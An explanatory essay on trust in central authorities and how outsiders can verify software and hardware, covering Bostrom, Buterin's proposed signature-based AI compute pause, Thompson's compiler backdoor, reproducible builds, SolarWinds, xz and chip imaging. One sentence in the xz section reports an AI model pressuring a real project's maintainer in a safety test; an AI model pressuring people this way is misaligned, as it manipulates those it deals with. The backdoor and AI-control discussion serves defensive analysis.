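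Marlinspike wants designers to accept that a few organisations will run the servers, but to use cryptography so that users need to trust them less. End-to-end encryption already works this way. He suggests that OpenSea could have run an ordinary website and published a transparency log, a public record in which anyone could detect later changes. This is close to Szabo's advice to simplify trusted parties that nobody can remove.

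### Someone to turn to

The security expert Schneier (2019), in *There's No Good Reason to Trust Blockchain Technology*, thinks that people already have ways of making strangers behave well, and that enthusiasts for decentralised money misunderstand trust when they treat it as a gap for mathematics to fill. He groups the existing methods into morals, reputation, institutions such as laws and courts, and security systems such as locks and audits. Morals and reputation work in small communities, but larger ones also need institutions and security systems. A bank has a reputation to protect, obeys regulations and pays for security technology. If a thief gets through anyway, the law limits how much the customer loses.

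A blockchain, he argues, moves some of the trust in a payment system, rather than removing it, from people and institutions to the cryptography, the software, the network and the user's own computer. Any of these can be a single point of failure, and the user often has no recourse when one fails. Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, lost $70,000 worth of bitcoin to a fraudster because bank payments are reversible and bitcoin payments aren't. Most people also can't judge the code they now depend on, so they choose a wallet or an exchange by its reputation, as they would a bank.

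The computer scientist Peter Gutmann (2019) agreed in *Schneier in Wired*, saying that if a conventional payment goes wrong, he trusts the bank, the courts or the regulators to sort it out. He compared blockchains to a car without seatbelts or brakes.

People also have to govern the code. In 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in the DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum, and took a large part of its money. Most of the Ethereum community then agreed to a *hard fork*, a break with the old rules that changed the shared record so that investors could recover their funds. Schneier cites the episode as evidence that someone always needs the power to override the rules. That power helped the investors, but they could not have known in advance who would decide or on what grounds, whereas a court has a procedure and usually allows an appeal.

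Schneier is right about recourse, but he is writing only about public blockchains. Much of what he says doesn't apply to a hospital that wants two of three signatures on its software updates, because the hospital still has its lawyers, contracts and regulator. Recourse also works best for losses that money can repair. A court can order a bank to refund a payment, but it can't get a dissident's messages back from the secret police, and it may be no use to someone whose own government is the attacker. Schneier suggests asking whether the ways to abuse trust in a new system are better or worse than in the old one. The old system is usually better for a bank customer in a well-run country, but it may not be for many other people.

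### One success is enough

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), makes the most sweeping case for central power. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. Nobody has drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

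To show what a black ball might look like, he imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. In reality, an atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are extremely hard to make, so only nine countries have the weapon. If the easy method had worked, Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could not have kept it secret for long, because other physicists would have found it. Governments could not have confiscated all the world's glass and metal, and sooner or later people would have destroyed cities.

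The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, no global authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people have a wide range of motives, including a few who would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly for it. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade. He distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability.

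| Kind | Bostrom's illustration | Who causes the disaster | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Easy nuclear weapons | Any individual or small group | Policing that stops almost every attempt, in every country |
| Type 2a | A nuclear first strike that is safe for the attacker | A few powerful states | A global authority that can restrain states |
| Type 2b | A much worse form of global warming | Huge numbers of people, each doing a little harm | A global authority that makes every state do its part |
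| Type 0 | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | Nobody on purpose | More caution by whoever gets there first, if those who follow are careful too |

Nuclear weapons that individuals could easily make would be the hardest case for decentralised defence. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon and that no punishment would deter them. In a world of eight billion, one in a million is 8,000 people, and police who stopped 99% of them would still miss 80. If the weapon were biological and a single release could kill billions, police would have to stop every one of them.

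Bostrom considers gentler remedies and finds them too weak. Stopping all technological progress would itself be a catastrophe. Slowing dangerous inventions and speeding up protective ones, which is also Buterin's idea, is worth trying but doesn't help if destruction stays easier than protection. Bostrom guesses that halving the number of people who want to destroy the world might lower the Type 1 risk by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows whether disaster would take thousands of such people or just one.

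That leaves policing and global governance. The "freedom tag" that Buterin quotes comes from Bostrom's description of what extreme policing might involve. Officers would watch the video that the software flags as suspicious and could send a drone or a police unit. He calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone on Earth would take less than 1% of the world's income. But one state that refused to police its own citizens could leave everyone exposed, so some vulnerabilities would also require a global authority. This is Varian's weakest link, with countries in place of clinics. Bostrom doesn't think the world can safely wait for a clear warning before building a surveillance system, because building one takes years and a blogger could publish a deadly recipe at any time.

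Bostrom claims only that nobody should be confident that the hypothesis is false. He doesn't say that the world should build such a system, since that would mean weighing dangers that he mostly leaves aside, though he names several. A world government would be a single point of failure, and if a harmful ideology captured it, political progress might end for good. Surveillance that a decent government builds but hardly uses would be "turnkey totalitarianism", which a worse government could switch on. He suggests reducing this danger by requiring several independent parties to give permission before the system can operate, which is a threshold scheme.

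His argument supports only the power to suppress acts that almost everyone condemns and to settle disputes between states that could devastate civilisation. It gives no reason to hand a hospital's records to a single vendor, because a bad vendor can do terrible harm without devastating civilisation.

### Clean air, captured levers and a pause button

Buterin and others who favour d/acc would rather make attacks fail than watch everyone who might attempt one. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, he imagines an engineered plague that kills 45% of the people it infects. It has a long incubation period and an R0 of 18, meaning that each case infects an average of 18 others when nobody is immune or taking precautions. Today such a plague might reach every major city before anyone noticed. In his hopeful version, people find it early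 by testing sewage and analysing social media, and air filters or ultraviolet lamps in every room remove much of the virus. These defences are passive, meaning they work without anyone identifying the attacker or changing their behaviour.

In his 2025 essay, Buterin tells a similar story about a milder pandemic in 2042. Filtering has already cut transmission heavily, and the outbreak dies away when 60% of people wear masks if their air tester detects the virus and stay at home if they are infected. The two diseases are different, but combining the numbers shows how much the filters might have to do. Suppose the 60% who cooperate infect nobody. The plague will then shrink only if the filters have already cut new infections per case to below 2.5, because 40% of 2.5 is 1. Starting from 18, the filters would have to prevent about 86% of infections. That seems very hard to achieve with machines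 that can't do much to stop infection between two people sharing a bed or a meal.

Clean air would still help, because it would slow an outbreak and give doctors more time. Bostrom also recommends better air filters, but he warns that such measures cover only some dangers and might protect people only for a while. Buterin told the interviewer that strong defences in one area can make up for weak ones in another. A listener who commented on the interview couldn't see how, and in the worst cases neither can I, because excellent computer security wouldn't help someone who had caught an engineered plague.

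The d/acc camp's other reply is that the central authority may itself be the attacker. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that a serious worldwide pause on AI would probably need something like a global government, which many factions would then try to seize for their own purposes. A body that began by banning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) might go on to ban genetic enhancement and then economic growth. I find the general point more convincing than this sequence. Bostrom's logic about single successes also applies to his own remedy, because would-be tyrants would need to capture a world government only once.

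Bostrom answers that refusing to build such a system might not prevent tyranny, because frightened governments could rush through a more brutal one after an attack. A careful project in calm times could prevent this. That is possible, but it depends on the project staying careful for decades, and Buterin's central argument is that nobody can count on that.

Yet Buterin himself accepts some central control over AI. If liability rules were not enough, he would want the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years, to give people time to prepare. One way would be to put a chip in industrial AI hardware, but not in consumer computers. The hardware would keep running only if it received a signature every week from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would work for every device, so the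 bodies could not switch off one country's machines and leave another's running.

This is a 3-of-3 threshold scheme, meaning that the machines keep running only if all three bodies approve. A single honest body can therefore impose a pause, but so can a dishonest, bankrupt or blackmailed one, which could shut down most of the world's AI computing for no good reason. Under a 2-of-3 rule, any body, honest or not, would need another to agree before it could stop anything. Buterin seems to have judged that failing to stop a dangerous AI would be worse than stopping a harmless one. That is reasonable in an emergency, though a false alarm would harm the hospitals and businesses that rely on AI.

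The proposal still requires a good deal of central control. Governments would have to agree on the three bodies, require manufacturers to fit the chip, and send inspectors to check that they had. The bodies would hold a permanent power over an industry, even if they never used it. This resembles Bostrom's suggestion that states build surveillance powers in advance and hold them in reserve. It is also the sort of power that Buterin warned people would fight over.

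But Buterin's version is much less frightening than Bostrom's. The three bodies could stop the machines but couldn't use the signatures to spy on anyone. Because the pause would hit every owner at once, a government would find it hard to exempt its own army or to cripple a rival. Buterin contrasts this with proposals for the United States to race ahead and then force limits on China, which he thinks would combine the dangers of an arms race with those of centralisation. He also hopes having to go online every week would be annoying enough to stop anyone from extending the scheme to home computers. I doubt this would hold back a determined government, because people already put up with many devices that stop working without a connection.

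He calls both liability and the pause "temporary stopgaps", because whatever needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in about five years. People might not have the better protection against hacking, disease and manipulation that they would need by then. A pause would also do nothing about a weapon that needs no AI. Dispersed defence does not yet protect against a bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery, and air filters would not deter a government that believed striking first was its only way to survive. Bostrom notes that there may be no protective technology against some weapons, perhaps including nuclear ones. If so, the world would stay vulnerable to them for as long as people knew how to make them.

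## Can outsiders check the software they run?

Szabo and Buterin both want outsiders to be able to inspect a trusted party's work. This is hard with software because the file people run is different from the code programmers read. Programmers write *source code*, which other programmers can read. A program called a *compiler* translates it into a file of machine instructions, which hardly anyone can read, and a hospital installs this file when it accepts an update. A vendor could publish flawless source code but ship a file made from different code. Outsiders therefore have to check both that the published source is harmless and that the file was made from it.

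### Thompson's compiler

Outsiders can check a program by compiling its source code themselves and comparing the result with the file they were given, but this check can fail. *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson's Turing Award lecture (Thompson, 1984), describes a compiler that adds a back door, or secret way in, to another program without leaving a trace in the source code of either the program or the compiler.

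People often write a compiler in the language that it translates, so they need the existing compiler to make the next one. This lets a compiler pass on knowledge that its source no longer contains. Thompson's innocent example is a character called the vertical tab. A programmer tells the compiler once that its code is 11, and from then on the source can simply define a vertical tab as a vertical tab. He used the same effect for the back door:

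1. He changed the compiler's source so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added code that accepted a secret password as well as the user's own. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have seen this.
2. He added a second change, which took effect when the compiler compiled a compiler and inserted both changes into the new one.
3. He compiled this source, installed the result as the official compiler, and deleted both changes from the source.

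The source code of the login program and the compiler now looked clean, but anyone who compiled that compiler source with the installed compiler got another infected compiler. A hospital that recompiled everything would get the back door too, and its files would match everyone else's. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

*Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) says that Thompson tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs, who never detected it. However, a set of notes called *Trusting Trust* says that somebody noticed something, because a bug made the compiler one byte longer each time it compiled itself. If so, the attack is easier to get wrong than the lecture suggests. But programmers often work around an odd fault without finding its cause, so a flawed version might survive for years.

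### Checking one compiler with another

Thompson's attack works as long as every new compiler descends from an infected one. In 1998 Henry Spencer suggested bringing in a second compiler from elsewhere, in a short online post. Wheeler (2009) worked out the method in detail in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. Here A is the suspect compiler, s is its published source, and T is the second compiler.

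| Step | What the checker does | If A is honest | If A is infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary check | Compile s with A | The result is identical to A | The result is identical to A |
| First compilation | Compile s with T, giving X | X does the same job as A | X does what s describes, without the infection |
| Second compilation | Compile s with X, giving Y | Y is identical to A | Y differs from A |

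The preliminary check shows only that A can reproduce itself, which an infected compiler can also do. X will normally look different from A, because T translates the source in its own way. But X and an uninfected A should produce identical files when they compile the same source, just as cooks following two different French translations of a recipe should bake the same cake. If c(s, T) means the result of compiling s with T, the test is whether Y = c(s, c(s, T)) matches A bit for bit. A never runs during these two compilations, so nothing hidden inside it can affect Y.

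In the table, A's makers used A itself to compile s. If they used a different compiler, such as an older version of A, the checker first compiles that compiler's source with T, then uses the result to compile s.

The test depends on several assumptions. The checker needs genuine copies of A and s. T must interpret the source as A's makers intended, including any non-standard language features, and the settings that affect the result must be the same. The compiler must also be *deterministic*, meaning the same input always gives the same output. If one of these conditions fails, the result is usually a false alarm, because the files differ for an innocent reason.

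The test assumes that T, the computer and the program that compares the files don't share A's sabotage. If any of them does, an infected A could pass. T can be sabotaged in other ways, as long as they don't affect this test. Wheeler recommends a T with as little as possible in common with A, perhaps from different makers, for a different processor, or from an original disk older than A. Repeating the test with several different compilers as T comes close to Buterin's "1 of N", because one clean compiler is enough to expose the infection.

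Wheeler made the method work on four compilers. One was deliberately corrupted, and another was GCC, a large compiler in industrial use, which took many failed attempts. He doesn't expect most people to run the test themselves. He suggests that government agencies or other widely trusted organisations run it and publish the hashes, and that people who distrust those organisations ask somebody else.

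### How much software can people rebuild?

The same need for determinism arises with all software. A reproducible build compiles software so that anyone who starts from the same source gets an identical program file. Ordinary builds often differ because the compiler's output includes the time, a folder name or a random number. Engineers fix this by removing these details or setting them to a standard value. Strangers can then compile the program separately and compare hashes.

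Volunteers have spent more than a decade doing this for Debian, a free operating system with tens of thousands of packages. Levsen (2026), in *reproduce.debian.net*, counts 4,347 fixes to reproducibility bugs and gives the Debian figures below, which are for ordinary PC processors. The other figures come from two studies described in Reproducible Builds' *July 2026 report* (2026), one of F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source Android apps, and one of PyPI, the main source of packages for the Python programming language.

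| Software | Share that matched when rebuilt |
|---|---|
| Debian's next release, May 2026 | 97.2% |
| Debian's current release, May 2026 | 95.6% |
| Security updates to the current release, May 2026 | 82.7% |
| F-Droid app versions that had matched when published | About 78% |
| Popular PyPI packages | 15.4% or 19.1%, depending on the rebuilding tool |

The figure for security updates is worrying because people need to install them quickly, but the group is small and only 15 source packages failed. *Reproducible Builds & Supply Chain Integrity*, a guide to a Linux distribution called StageX, gives older figures for other systems: about 90% for Fedora, about 89% for Arch Linux and above 95% for openSUSE Tumbleweed.

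Debian also runs a stress test, which changes the conditions between builds to find hidden causes of variation. Cascadian (2026), in *Beyond Trusting Open Source Software*, puts Debian's overall share at about 96%. The figures in the table come from an easier test that recreates the original conditions as closely as possible and compares the result with the file Debian distributes. Gevers (2026), in *bits from the release team*, argues that the easier test is the one that matters to users, who want to know about the files on their own machines. He is right, but a build that passes the stress test will be easier for a stranger to repeat in ten years.

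Software becomes harder to check over time. The F-Droid study tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that had once matched. It could still compile 83% of them, and 94% of those matched. Most of the failures occurred because other software that the app needed was no longer available. Keeping a program checkable therefore requires maintenance.

Many of the differences behind the low PyPI figures are harmless, so the figures don't mean that most Python packages are suspect. A tool that allows for harmless differences accepted 60.2% of one set of rebuilds and 78.9% of another, counting only those that started from equivalent source. But users then have to rely on the tool's rules for what counts as harmless, and Wheeler warned that it is extremely difficult to show that a difference doesn't matter when an attacker may have put it there. Bit-for-bit equality is valuable because nobody has to judge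 which differences matter.

A distributor can also undo a developer's efforts to let outsiders check an app. Signal publishes its code, but Google's Play Store broke reproducible builds for the app, according to Reproducible Builds' *October 2025 report* (2025).

Debian owes its recent progress partly to central authority. In May 2026 its release team began to block new packages that nobody could reproduce and existing ones that had stopped being reproducible. Levsen calls full reproducibility "a political decision and nothing technical". The team still grants exceptions and has not removed older packages that fail. The team's use of blocking supports Marlinspike's claim that a central authority can change a system faster than persuasion can, but here the authority used its power to make itself easier to check.

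### Who compares the results?

A reproducible package protects users only once someone reproduces it. Levsen counts five or six parties that run rebuilding services for Debian, about five for Arch and one for Fedora. He asks his audience to start more, "Because do you really want to put all your trust in me???" In *debian-repro-status 0.4.0 released*, kpcyrd (2026) points out that three web addresses may belong to only two operators, and has not found a reliable way for a program to tell.

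Five rebuilders is a small number but much better than one, provided that users act on their findings. Debian (2026) now includes an optional tool called repro-threshold, which lets a computer require confirmation from several rebuilders before it installs a package. A hospital could, for example, require that three of five rebuilders had produced the same file. This is a threshold scheme, but the rebuilders confirm only where the file came from, not whether it is safe.

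The rebuilders also share a weakness because they recreate the original conditions, including the original compiler. If that compiler carried Thompson's back door, all five would produce the same infected file and report a perfect match.

### Starting from 357 bytes

One way round this is to stop relying on ready-made compilers. A Linux distribution normally starts from a set of ready-made programs that builds everything else. According to the manual of Guix, another free operating system, the usual set is about 250 MB and next to impossible to audit. In 2023 Guix replaced the starting point of this process with a 357-byte program, about as long as four or five lines of print.

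The program, called hex0, reads pairs of digits and letters and writes each pair as one byte. Its source is a list of those pairs with comments, so a patient person can compare the source with the program byte by byte. *The Full-Source Bootstrap* (Janneke, 2023) describes how hex0 builds a slightly more capable tool, which builds another, and so on up to a simple compiler. That compiler builds Mes, a small C compiler, which leads through a series of old compilers to a modern GCC and more than 22,000 packages. Every later step starts from source code that people can read, so no infected compiler can stay hidden in the chain.

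Guix still relies on more than hex0. A separate program of about 25 MB, more than 70,000 times the size of hex0, directs the first builds. The builds also run on an existing Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) and on chips that nobody has built from source. Modern compilers make the work harder too. Cascadian explains that version 1.95 of the Rust compiler needs version 1.94, which needs 1.93, and so on. An independent compiler could once start this chain only at 1.54 but can now start it at 1.90, which cuts the remaining steps from 41 to 5.

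The StageX distribution combines these ideas. It starts from a 181-byte program, rejects any package that isn't reproducible, and requires at least two maintainers to build each package on different machines and sign the same result. One bad maintainer or infected build server should not be able to release a package alone. StageX shows that strict rules are possible, but its reproducibility rate isn't comparable with Debian's, because rejecting every package that fails guarantees a rate of 100%.

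### SolarWinds

SolarWinds, an American company, sold a program called Orion that organisations used to monitor their computer networks. In 2020 it emerged that intruders had got into the system that built Orion and inserted a back door during the build. SolarWinds then signed the altered program with its genuine key. Customers' computers confirmed that the signature was valid and installed the program. The StageX guide says the back door went unnoticed for months and compromised thousands of organisations, including several US federal agencies.

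The signature could not show that the file came from SolarWinds' source code. The intruders had changed the build and left the programmers' source alone, which was a less subtle attack than Thompson's self-copying compiler. A second build on a clean machine could therefore have exposed the change.

The guide attributes the delay to the lack of reproducible builds, but that is only part of the explanation. Orion's source was secret, so customers could not have rebuilt it even if the build had been deterministic. SolarWinds could have rebuilt it itself, or given the source in confidence to an auditor. Wheeler proposed something similar for secret software, with trusted organisations checking the source and publishing only hashes. SolarWinds later announced a system with reproducible builds and parallel checks, which may well stop the same attack, but outsiders still can't verify the company's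 claims about it.

The case is therefore strong evidence for a second, independent build but weaker evidence for open source. Two teams inside one company, each building the software separately, might have been enough, unless the intruders had reached both.

### xz

The source code was public in the second case, but that didn't help much. xz is a compression tool that many Linux systems include. In March 2024 an engineer noticed that logins had become slow, looked for the cause, and found a back door in xz. One of the project's maintainers had put it there after earning the others' trust over time.

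Open-source projects often publish their code in two places. Programmers work in a public *repository*, which records every change, and a maintainer occasionally packages a *release archive* for the people who prepare software for Debian and similar systems. *Attestable builds* (2025) explains that maintainers commonly generate some build files by hand and add them to the archive. The xz archive contained a malicious file that was not in the repository. The rest of the back door was in the repository, disguised as test data.

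Reproducible builds would not have stopped this. A rebuilder who started from the release archive would have compiled the malicious file too and got a perfect match. That match would have ruled out tampering by the packagers, who were not the problem. Comparing the archive with the repository could have revealed the extra file, if anyone had done so and understood what they saw.

Such comparisons are hard because honest archives differ from their repositories too. Yan Li and colleagues, whose work Reproducible Builds summarises, studied 2,984 popular Python packages and tried to match each archive to the exact point in the repository it came from. Relying on version labels seemed to work for 85% of them. Auditors would have had to go through more than 10.3 million recorded changes to match the rest. The researchers' method of matching file contents cut this to under 65,000. That makes automatic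 warnings much more practical, but people still have to judge what the differences mean. A maintainer with access to the repository could also put the entire back door there, and the comparison would not reveal it.

xz is awkward for both camps. An outsider with no official position found the back door, and others could confirm it because they had the code. This is what people who favour openness hope will happen. But the engineer was investigating slow logins, not reviewing xz, and a better-written back door might not have slowed anything down. Public code gave many people the chance to look and gave nobody the duty, which is the free riding that Varian's best-shot case predicts. A company that paid reviewers might have done better, though it would also have had to suspect a trusted colleague.

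Attackers may also find it easier to pressure maintainers in future. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, an AI model pressured the maintainer of a real software project.

### What a proof can add

Since reviewers miss things, some engineers use *formal verification*. They prove mathematically that a program meets a *specification*, an exact statement of what it should do. Unlike a test, which tries only some of the possible inputs, a proof covers all of them. For example, a hospital's specification might require that only a patient's own doctors can open that patient's record. If someone proves that the records program meets this specification, no sequence of clicks will let anyone else open the record.

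The proof covers only what the specification mentions. If the hospital forgot to mention backup copies in the specification, a program that sent them to a stranger could still pass. Similarly, a proof that xz restores every compressed file correctly could have remained valid with the back door in place, because the specification would have covered compression but not logins.

Wheeler's work on compilers illustrates both the strength and the limits of proof. He used an automated theorem prover to show that if the second compilation matches and his assumptions hold, the compiler corresponds to its source. Others can check the logic for themselves, but the proof can't establish whether the second compiler someone uses contains the same sabotage as the first. A proof about source code also doesn't automatically apply to the file that the computer runs, so verified programs still need a trustworthy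 compiler and a chip that works as its makers describe.

The main obstacle used to be the amount of work required. Specialists could spend far longer on a proof than on the program itself, so they mostly verified small, critical pieces of software. By 2026 AI systems were writing long proofs that a computer could check, which has greatly reduced this work. People who don't want to trust the AI or its maker can check the proofs themselves, because anyone can run a small program that rejects invalid steps. Deciding what the software should do is still slow, and it matters more when proofs are easy to produce. If an AI also writes the specification, it could correctly prove that the software meets a specification that is itself wrong.

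### Measuring what outsiders catch

The SolarWinds attack shows that software with a valid signature can still contain a back door, and the xz attack shows that the same is true of software that can be rebuilt perfectly. We can't estimate from either case how often outsiders catch back doors, because nobody knows how many are still undiscovered.

Researchers could test this by planting harmless but suspicious changes in open projects and in the products of closed vendors, with the permission of a few senior people, and stopping them before they reached real users. Some changes would go into the source, some into release archives and some into the build. The researchers would record how many the reviewers found and how long they took. Rebuilders should find nearly all the changes to the build, and if they didn't, the high percentages for Debian would be much weaker evidence than they seem.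 The changes to the source would test the main disagreement, whether volunteers who are free to look do better than employees whose job it is.

Researchers should also count how many computers reject an update that no independent party has rebuilt. If hardly any do, a rebuilder may still discover a bad update, but only after hospitals have installed it.

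## Can checking reach the hardware?

A reproducible build protects a hospital only if the chip that runs the program is trustworthy. A chip can leak the hospital's keys even if five strangers compiled the program and got the same file. Hardware is also much harder to check. Anyone with a computer can recompile a program, but making a modern chip takes a factory that costs billions of dollars. Outsiders therefore can't make their own copy to compare, and a finished chip has no hash they could check instead.

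A chip passes through a long chain of suppliers, many of them closed to outsiders. Designers write its logic in something like source code. Software turns the logic into a layout, a drawing of every transistor and wire. A factory called a foundry prints the layout on silicon, and other companies package the chip, solder it to a board and ship it. Someone at any of these steps could add a backdoor, as Thompson did with his compiler, and the original logic would still look clean.

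The label on a chip doesn't prove much either. The hardware engineer Andrew "bunnie" Huang once investigated a faulty batch of microSD cards by dissolving their casings. Huang (2023) recalls in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* that the cards were all labelled as the same Kingston 2 GB product but varied greatly inside. He suspected that some came from unauthorised production runs.

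Opening a few samples often reveals widespread sabotage but usually misses targeted sabotage. Suppose a laboratory takes apart 100 devices from a shipment of 10,000. If 1% of the devices were sabotaged, the laboratory has about a 64% chance of finding at least one. If an attacker altered only the five devices going to one hospital, the chance falls to about 5%. With software, each hospital can check the hash of its own copy instead of relying on a sample.

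### Seeing through silicon

Most ways of looking inside a chip either destroy it or require the owner to send it away. A scanning electron microscope can show individual transistors, but only after someone has stripped off the layers covering them. One kind of high-energy X-ray imaging leaves the chip whole but needs a light source the size of a building, so the owner would have to post the device to a laboratory and trust everyone who handled it on the way back.

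Huang's method, IRIS (short for "infra-red, in situ"), lets owners examine the chip they will use, already soldered into the product. Silicon lets through infrared light with wavelengths above about 1,000 nanometres, and ordinary camera sensors can detect some of this light once the owner removes the filter that blocks it. The owner shines an infrared lamp on the back of the chip and photographs the light reflected by its lowest metal layer. The signal is about 100 times weaker than in ordinary photography, but a brighter lamp and an exposure of several seconds compensate. The method works only if the packaging leaves the back of the chip bare, as it does on many phone chips.

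Infrared light is too coarse to show a chip's smallest parts. In Huang's first pictures, each pixel covered more than a thousandth of a millimetre, while a logic gate (a tiny circuit that performs one step of a calculation) can be smaller than that. How much a saboteur could hide depends on the chip's generation. Manufacturers label generations in nanometres (nm), with lower numbers for newer chips with smaller parts. Huang (2024), in *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates*, estimates that IRIS has a reasonable chance of counting every gate on a 130 nm chip. At 22 nm, it can limit hidden additions to a couple of dozen flip-flops, circuits that each store one bit. On the most advanced chips, it might reliably catch only changes that need hundreds of extra gates.

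Huang has also built a machine that photographs a whole chip in minutes. He expects a few people to own such machines and publish reference pictures, which others can compare with rougher pictures of their own chips. The machine owners would have much the same role as Debian's rebuilders. Someone still has to judge whether two pictures match, however.

Some changes don't show up on camera. A saboteur could alter the chemical treatment of a few transistors without changing their shape, or reroute wires in the upper layers of metal. To catch changes too small for the camera, Huang would use electrical self-tests. Nearly every chip contains test circuits that feed in patterns of bits and read out the results. A sabotaged chip could detect the test and give correct answers until it ended, but if the test is demanding enough, this takes so many extra gates that they show up on camera. Huang admits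 that combining the two methods gives high confidence, not certainty. The combination also requires manufacturers to share their test patterns, which they almost always keep secret.

An infrared camera alone can already reveal hidden memory in a chip. Huang (2026), in *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust*, explains that a designer could hide several kilobytes of memory that respond only to a secret sequence of commands. Software would have almost no chance of finding this memory, and an attacker could use it to prepare an attack. But even the smallest separate block of memory is easy to see in an infrared image, so an owner can count the blocks and compare them with the published design. Someone who could customise the memory at the foundry might still hide a few dozen bytes, enough for a copy of a secret key, but they would also have to hide the circuits that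 use it.

### Forty planted changes

A laboratory can look much more closely at a chip if it destroys it. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Kison and colleagues (2023) compared electron-microscope pictures of four chips with their design files. The group had both the chips and the files because one of the researchers, Thorben Moos, had designed chips for his doctorate. They couldn't add sabotage to finished chips, so they altered the files (Ruhr University Bochum, *Detecting manipulations in microchips*). If the software could find the resulting mismatches, it should also be able to find changes made to a chip whose file was unaltered.

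A "red team" made ten changes to each file at random positions, either adding a logic cell (a standard small circuit) or replacing one with another. A "blue team" removed silicon from the back of each chip, took thousands of pictures and used software to look for differences. It did not know what or where the changes were.

| Chip generation | Logic cells on the chip | Planted changes found | False alarms |
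|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes. All three that it missed were replacements on the 28 nm chip, where different cells look more alike. Dust and debris caused 161 of the 517 false alarms. On the 28 nm chip, the software flagged 367 cells, of which seven were real changes, so an examiner would have to check about fifty flags to find each real change, which is tedious but feasible. Puschner and colleagues report that imaging each chip took 23 to 53 hours and running the software took another two to five. They expect better microscopes and software to improve the results.

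This is good evidence that a laboratory can catch a foundry that adds or swaps circuits, at least down to 40 nm. But the red team placed its changes at random, while a real saboteur would pick the ones hardest to see. Puschner and colleagues also assume that the original layout can be trusted. If the designers had put in a back door, the chip would still match the layout, much as a rebuilt copy of xz matched the official one.

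### Chips that owners can program or read

Huang's Precursor, a pocket-sized device for keeping secrets, avoids some of these problems with a reprogrammable chip called an FPGA. An FPGA leaves the factory as a grid of general-purpose circuits, and its owner loads a file that connects them into a particular processor. The owner can read the processor's design and change it. A saboteur at the factory doesn't know which circuits will later handle the passwords, so an attack is harder to plan. Owners still have to trust the blank chip and the software that turns the design into the file. Huang keeps his own passwords on a Precursor, but says it is expensive because FPGAs are.

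Ordinary chips are cheaper, and some now have published designs. One is OpenTitan, a *root of trust*, which is a small chip on which the rest of a computer's security depends. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced in March that, after seven years of development by Google and others, the chip was in Chromebooks on sale to the public. Nuvoton manufactures it, and lowRISC, one of the organisations behind the design, expected Google to start using it in data centres later in 2026. *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC, describes how the institute tested the chip under a strong attack model, which led to several improvements. The institute worked with the design teams, but anyone can study the design without permission.

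"Open" can refer to the logic, the layout or the manufacture of a chip, and each lets outsiders check something different.

| What is open | What outsiders can check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Whether the design contains mistakes or back doors | OpenTitan, and most of Huang's Baochip-1x |
| Layout, including the design software and the foundry's rules | Whether the layout follows the logic | Basilisk, a 130 nm chip |
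| Manufacture | Whether a particular chip follows the layout | None, so someone has to inspect the chip |

In *Baochip-1x*, Huang describes a 22 nm security chip. He had it made cheaply by adding his own processor to unused space on a chip from the company Crossbar. He says anyone can read the design of every part that computes with data. The closed parts, such as the USB connection and the voltage regulators, should only carry data or supply power. Huang compares them to wires, because what goes in at one end should come out at the other, but he concedes he can't rule out a back door in them.

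Publishing the logic has already brought some useful scrutiny that a secret design would have prevented. A reader noticed that one of Crossbar's encryption circuits seemed to use a form of protection that researchers had shown in 2005 to be weak. Huang, who hadn't designed that circuit, thought the reader could well be right, and Crossbar published a reply explaining its choices.

Opening the layout is harder. *Basilisk* (2025) presents a chip that can run Linux and whose logic, design software and foundry rules are all public. It was the largest such chip that its designers knew of, but it uses 130 nm technology, which is about 25 years old. According to *Toward Open-Source Chiplets for HPC and AI* (2025), a fully open design would let third parties verify every step from logic to layout. But commercial design software still clearly outperforms open software, and only the foundries can publish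 the rules for their advanced processes. Huang thinks fully open chips could take more than a decade to compete on price, so he settled for a mostly open one.

### Letting the chip vouch for the computer

A hospital that rents computers from a cloud company can't photograph their chips, but it can use remote attestation as a compromise. The chip maker gives each processor a secret key. When the rented computer loads the hospital's program, the processor computes the program's hash, signs it with that key and sends it to the hospital. The hospital checks the signature against the maker's certificate and the hash against one from a reproducible build. The processor also encrypts the program's memory to stop the cloud company from reading it. Engineers call the protected area a secure enclave or a trusted execution environment.

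Like Hal Finney's digital token, this moves trust from the operator to the hardware maker. That is often a good trade, but the hospital cannot audit the maker, which Huang calls "deferred trust". In Buterin's notation the arrangement is still 1 of 1, and a flaw in one maker's design can affect customers of every cloud company that uses its processors.

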